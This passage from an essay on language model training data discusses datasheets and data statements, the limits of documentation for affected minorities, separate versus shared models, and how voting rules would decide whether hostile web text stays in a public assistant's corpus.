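*Documentation.* Rogers's remedy builds on two proposals from 2018. Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, in which the makers of a dataset explain why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and what it is suitable for. Bender and Friedman proposed data statements, which concentrate on language. A data statement records why the makers chose the texts, which variety of the language the texts represent, who the speakers and annotators were, and in what situation people spoke or wrote.

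A good data statement for the assistant would report that members of the minority wrote only 3 percent of the pages about them. An official could then refuse to buy the model, and a journalist could ask why the developer had done nothing. A vague statement such as "filtered for quality and safety" would hardly help, because a developer could write it whether they had removed the hostile pages or removed the minority's complaints for quoting insults.

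Documentation also informs buyers and researchers more than the people affected. A child who asks the assistant about a classmate's religion won't read the datasheet, and the classmate may never learn that anyone asked. Even complete documentation doesn't prevent the developer from training on the hostile text.

Under Goldberg's proposal of two kinds of language model, a university could train a research model on the unaltered text, while the country's tax office used a model with different training text or more post-training. Both choices are defensible, and neither team has to persuade the other that its corpus is right, as long as nobody uses the research model in a school.

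Separate models for separate communities would work less well. The minority could commission its own assistant, though it has so little text that it would probably have to adapt someone else's base model, as the Indian developers did. That assistant would help members who used it, but landlords, teachers and employers from the majority would still consult the other assistant about them. Letting each community choose its own model protects people from other groups' values only when the model's answers affect nobody outside the community.

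The tax office's assistant therefore needs a common decision, and the outcome can depend on the voting rule. A random panel of 50 citizens would include three members of the minority on average, with a 4.5 percent chance (0.94^50) of including none. Suppose 70 percent of the majority and nobody in the minority want to keep the hostile pages at full weight. Then 66 percent of the country (0.94 × 70) is in favour, and the proposal wins an ordinary vote. It fails if it needs a majority within each group, which is a stricter form of what Polis looks for.

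That rule protects the minority from new decisions against it, but it also lets the majority block a proposal to reduce the hostile text. If the panel reaches no agreement, the developer still has to train on something, so the government would need to choose a default before the vote. If the default is the unaltered crawl, the majority gets what it wants by refusing to agree.
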